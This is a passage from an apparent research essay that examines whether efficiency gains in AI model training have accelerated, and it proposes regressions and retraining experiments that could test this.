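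The harder problem is that some post-training gains came before 2023, so they are not part of a recent speed-up. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that these early gains were substantial, but the estimates vary too much between tasks to calculate a yearly rate from them.

The argument also requires k to have stayed constant. Mertens and colleagues provide some support for this, as they let the effect of compute differ across three periods from 2022 to 2025 and found no statistically significant change. But their data exclude reasoning models, so the result does not show that k stayed constant for the models behind the acceleration.

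### One regression over three periods

Mertens and colleagues come closest to comparing earlier and later rates with one method and one data set, although their data cover only October 2022 to March 2025. Efficiency rose 7.5-fold between their first period and their last, and their regression coefficients show when that gain occurred. The midpoints of the first and second periods are about 10.5 months apart, and those of the second and third are about 9 months apart.

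| Models included | Number | Gain from first to second period | Gain from second to third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.8× | 0.97× |
| Major developers | 122 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 0.6× | 2.8× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 40× | 1.3× |

In the full sample, efficiency rose in the first step and then stayed flat. Among major developers, growth was roughly steady overall, but it accelerated for their smaller models and slowed sharply for their larger ones. The apparent trend in recent progress therefore depends heavily on which row is used.

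These differences may be mostly noise. In the full sample, the two period effects differ by only 0.01, while their standard errors are 0.18 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the estimate of almost no growth would be consistent with actual growth of up to about 5× a year. The effects share a baseline period, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but the published coefficients do not include the covariance needed to calculate it. For the smaller models of major developers, neither period effect differs significantly from zero.

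The mix of models could also have changed. Most of the 809 are open-weight models from a public leaderboard, and many were adapted from the same 211 base models. When an adapted model's training data are unknown, the study uses the number of tokens its base model was trained on. An influx of good or bad adaptations could therefore look like a change in efficiency.

### The missing analysis

A direct test would apply one method to one data set that covers both periods. With a capability index, the equation could be

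capability = b + k[ln C + g(t − t0) + d × max(0, t − t*)].

Here C is training compute, t is the release date, t0 is a reference date and t* is a breakpoint chosen in advance. The log growth rate is g before the breakpoint and g + d after it. The interval for d would show whether the later rate is higher, without comparing two studies that measure different things. Adding a term for each developer would remove lasting differences between companies, and letting k change at t* would show whether the result depends on holding k constant.

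Testing whether the later rates are higher is difficult because capability indexes contain few early models and developers rarely publish training compute for later ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* identifies compute figures for models released after 2024 as the data most needed to estimate efficiency growth. For reasoning models, those figures would have to include the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the capability scores would have to come from tests with a fixed amount of compute per answer.

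Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so a partial version of this test is possible now. They tried linear and quadratic time trends to check whether release dates had distorted their comparison of developers. A quadratic term is also a simple test for acceleration, but they didn't use it to measure a change in pace.

Researchers could also extend the earlier study by running its text-prediction tests on open-weight models released since 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published their code and tested 25 of the models in their study themselves. Using the same tests would keep the measure of performance constant and show whether progress in pretraining alone had sped up. Newer models may have seen more of the test passages during training, though, which would make their methods look better than they are.

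An experiment could avoid both the missing compute figures and the selection bias that Whitfill described. Researchers would train models at several scales using the complete recipes from 2019, 2023 and 2026, including the data. They would then compare the yearly gain from 2019 to 2023 with the yearly gain from 2023 to 2026, at the same scores and budgets. Patel and Han have run a similar experiment at small scale, without post-training. Larger runs would show whether any acceleration depends on scale, and repeating them with each year's post-training would distinguish faster progress in pretraining from the effect of adding post-training.
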